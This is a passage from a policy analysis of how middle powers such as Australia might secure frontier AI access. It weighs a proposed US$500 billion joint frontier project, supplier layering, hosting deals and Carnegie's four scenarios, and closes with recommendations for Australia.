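He estimates the cost at about US$500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, though he thinks the order of magnitude is right.

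| Item | Cost (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American laboratories | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Computing power until the new centres open | 25 |
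| Electricity, grid improvements and new power plants | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the likely founding members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on Washington for security. The project would resemble a private company, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. Members would be unable to withdraw most of the money they committed.

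The United States could stop the project by refusing to sell it chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials from American industry. He hopes that Nvidia, which would lose customers and supplies in such a dispute, would argue the coalition's case in Washington. The shield would use up the members' best leverage on a single project, and Leicht admits it is a highly risky bet.

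If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch. It would then give its members more than any other strategy: people who had trained a frontier model, complete access to that model for testing and cyber defence, and leverage when negotiating standards with Washington and Beijing. Until then, members would gain mainly expertise, and if the project failed, they would own another model that lagged behind the frontier.

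Leicht himself concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* also argues that a state-backed attempt would fail, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over US$100 billion and governments have a poor record with this kind of research. It cites Quaero, a now largely forgotten rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005.

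Smaller versions of the idea also have problems. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", under which countries would pool large training runs, computing power and testing but keep control of how they use the results. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings admits that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. ECFR wants a club of middle powers to look for cheaper technical approaches. Leicht considers this worth trying but unlikely to succeed, since a developer with more chips and researchers would probably find a new approach first.

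### Whether another frontier developer would add to the race

A joint project could also make AI more dangerous. Developers are under pressure to release models quickly because a rival may overtake them while they test. An additional rival increases that pressure and makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. If each of five developers independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause, all five would agree about 33 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth would reduce this to 26 per cent. Real decisions aren't independent, but each additional developer is one more that can refuse.

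Supporters can reply that the project would also give more governments a direct say over how frontier AI is built. At present only the United States and China have full legal authority over frontier developers. A coalition could order its own laboratory to admit evaluators or stop a training run, and could offer to restrain itself if others did the same. The project might also face less commercial pressure. Leicht expects it not to chase consumers and investors for its first years, and the article on the OECD's site suggests it could aim for reliability instead of the highest benchmark scores.

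The reply is weaker for the project Leicht actually describes. He keeps the czars separate from technical work and wants them to warn governments that come too close to impeding progress. Governments that had spent US$500 billion to catch up would also want quick results, and a laboratory trying to close a gap has an incentive to shorten its tests. The project would therefore probably intensify the race while it was catching up, and its governments could offer meaningful restraint only once they had a frontier model.

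A modest national model would do little to intensify the race, because the leaders wouldn't fear it. Hosting frontier developers might intensify it more than people notice. These developers are short of power and data centres, so a country that provides both quickly helps them train larger models sooner. If that country also gets evaluators access to the training runs, it gains some say over frontier development without creating another competitor.

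### Layering partial measures

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries combine several cheaper measures so that losing any one supplier causes limited damage. Countries would first list the withdrawal of frontier models as a national risk. Important organisations would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practise switching to it. Where suppliers agreed, contracts would require them to give notice before withdrawing a model.

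Governments would meanwhile negotiate with Washington for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They would also pay for testing, training and ordinary cyber security. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with little money almost certainly gets more protection today from better basic security than from training models.

The reserve model needs hardware as well as stored weights. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. A large cluster costs US$30,000 to US$50,000 per chip. At that rate, one 64-chip installation would cost about US$2 million to US$3 million, and a government would need many of them to serve its hospitals and agencies at once. The Economist also recommends local data centres as insurance, but notes that connecting one to the grid takes about three years on average in Britain and India.

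Chatham House calls a similar approach hedging and cites Japan, which buys American chips and models while funding Japanese-language models for government services. It warns that hedging requires skilled staff to make different systems work together, and that buying from rival powers may make all of them suspicious. Layering can also fail if a ministry never practises with its reserve model, because the model may not work when needed.

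Layering directly funds the expertise that testing and rule-writing require, and it guarantees access to open-weight models. Access to unreleased American models still depends on goodwill or law. Layering also creates almost no new leverage, so a country that wants a developer to change something has to rely on its market, legislation and allies.

### Which strategy suits which future

The best strategy depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy's scheme for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, defines four scenarios by how fast the best models improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones. The scenarios are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

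In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Developers learn to prevent distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies restrict the best models. Winter-Levy suggests that the best option for some middle powers here is a place in the supply chain, or some other mutual dependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. If Leicht's premises are also true, this is the only world in which a joint frontier project might be worth its price.

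Tiered Access fits a world where the gap is large but progress is slower. Governments would have time to negotiate, so alignment and hosting deals with written guarantees look most useful. *Diffuse and Democratize*, a Georgetown University paper on American AI strategy, describes a similar world in which bottlenecks persist, smaller states depend on whoever controls the infrastructure, and setting standards becomes a powerful source of influence.

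In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the gap is small. Everyone can get nearly the best models, so countries compete on how quickly their companies and public services can change. The best strategy in this world is to adopt AI rapidly, with several suppliers and strong cyber defences. In Adopt for Advantage, where progress is slow and the gap is small, countries can adopt AI more slowly, and a modest national model would stay useful for longer. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) also recommends adoption to middle powers, as the race in which they can compete and even lead.

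| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World: supply-chain leverage, or a joint frontier model in the extreme case | Transform or Die: rapid adoption, several suppliers, strong defences |
| Slower progress | Tiered Access: alignment or hosting with written guarantees | Adopt for Advantage: steady adoption, perhaps a national model |

The scenarios also change safety governance. When the gap is large, only a few companies have models with the most dangerous capabilities, so rules can target those companies, but foreign testers struggle to get access to the models. When the gap is small, any government can download and test a nearly equivalent model, but criminals can download it too, and no regulator can recall the copies. A testing institute and good cyber defences are useful in all four scenarios, while a national model or a joint project is worthwhile only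 in some.

AI has progressed quickly in 2026, and the gap between open-weight and closed models varies by task. Open-weight models are generally months behind, but they were much less reliable on the hardest hacking tests in July. Winter-Levy thinks the world may move between scenarios, which is a reason for governments to prefer measures they can expand or drop later.

### Australia's choice

| Strategy | Expertise | Access | Leverage | Main public cost |
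|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting training runs | Little, unless Australians work on the runs | Whatever the contract grants, subject to American orders | Greatest before construction | Power, land and copyright concessions |
| Controlling a key supply | None in testing | Negotiable | Strong but risky to use | Decades of investment |
| Aligning with the United States | Shared by American testers | Good while relations are good | Very little | Freedom to work with others |
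| Modest national model | Smaller training runs | Its own model | A better fallback in negotiations | Under US$10 million to hundreds of millions |
| Joint frontier model | Frontier training | One frontier model | A model to trade | About US$500 billion, shared |
| Layering | Testing and operation | Open-weight models, and others by agreement | Existing law and market | Tens to low hundreds of millions of US dollars, plus tens of millions a year |

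Australia can rule out two of these strategies. It controls no supply that AI developers can't get elsewhere, and a joint frontier model would cost too much. If the EU, Canada and Australia split Leicht's US$500 billion in proportion to the size of their economies, Australia would pay about 8 per cent, or US$10 billion a year for four years. That is more than a thousand times the average annual budget of its AI Safety Institute. Australia already gets most of the benefits of alignment through its alliance with the United States, though the events of June showed the limits of those benefits.

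The two remaining strategies, layering and hosting, work well together. Layering would give Australia testers and a fallback at a price it can afford, but little leverage. Hosting offers leverage for a limited time, and the testers would know what to ask for. The government could approve a training centre only if the institute gets early access, places for its staff on training runs, prompt incident reports and reserved computing power. It could offer copyright certainty in the same agreement instead of granting it beforehand.

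The Australian government will have to settle these terms soon. Wroe notes that AI companies are already planning their computing for 2027 and 2028, and Canada, Japan and Norway are competing for the same investment. If Australia asks for too much, the companies may go elsewhere. Australia would then lose jobs and some influence, but if the government had also paid for testers and stored open-weight models, it would still have the testers and the models.
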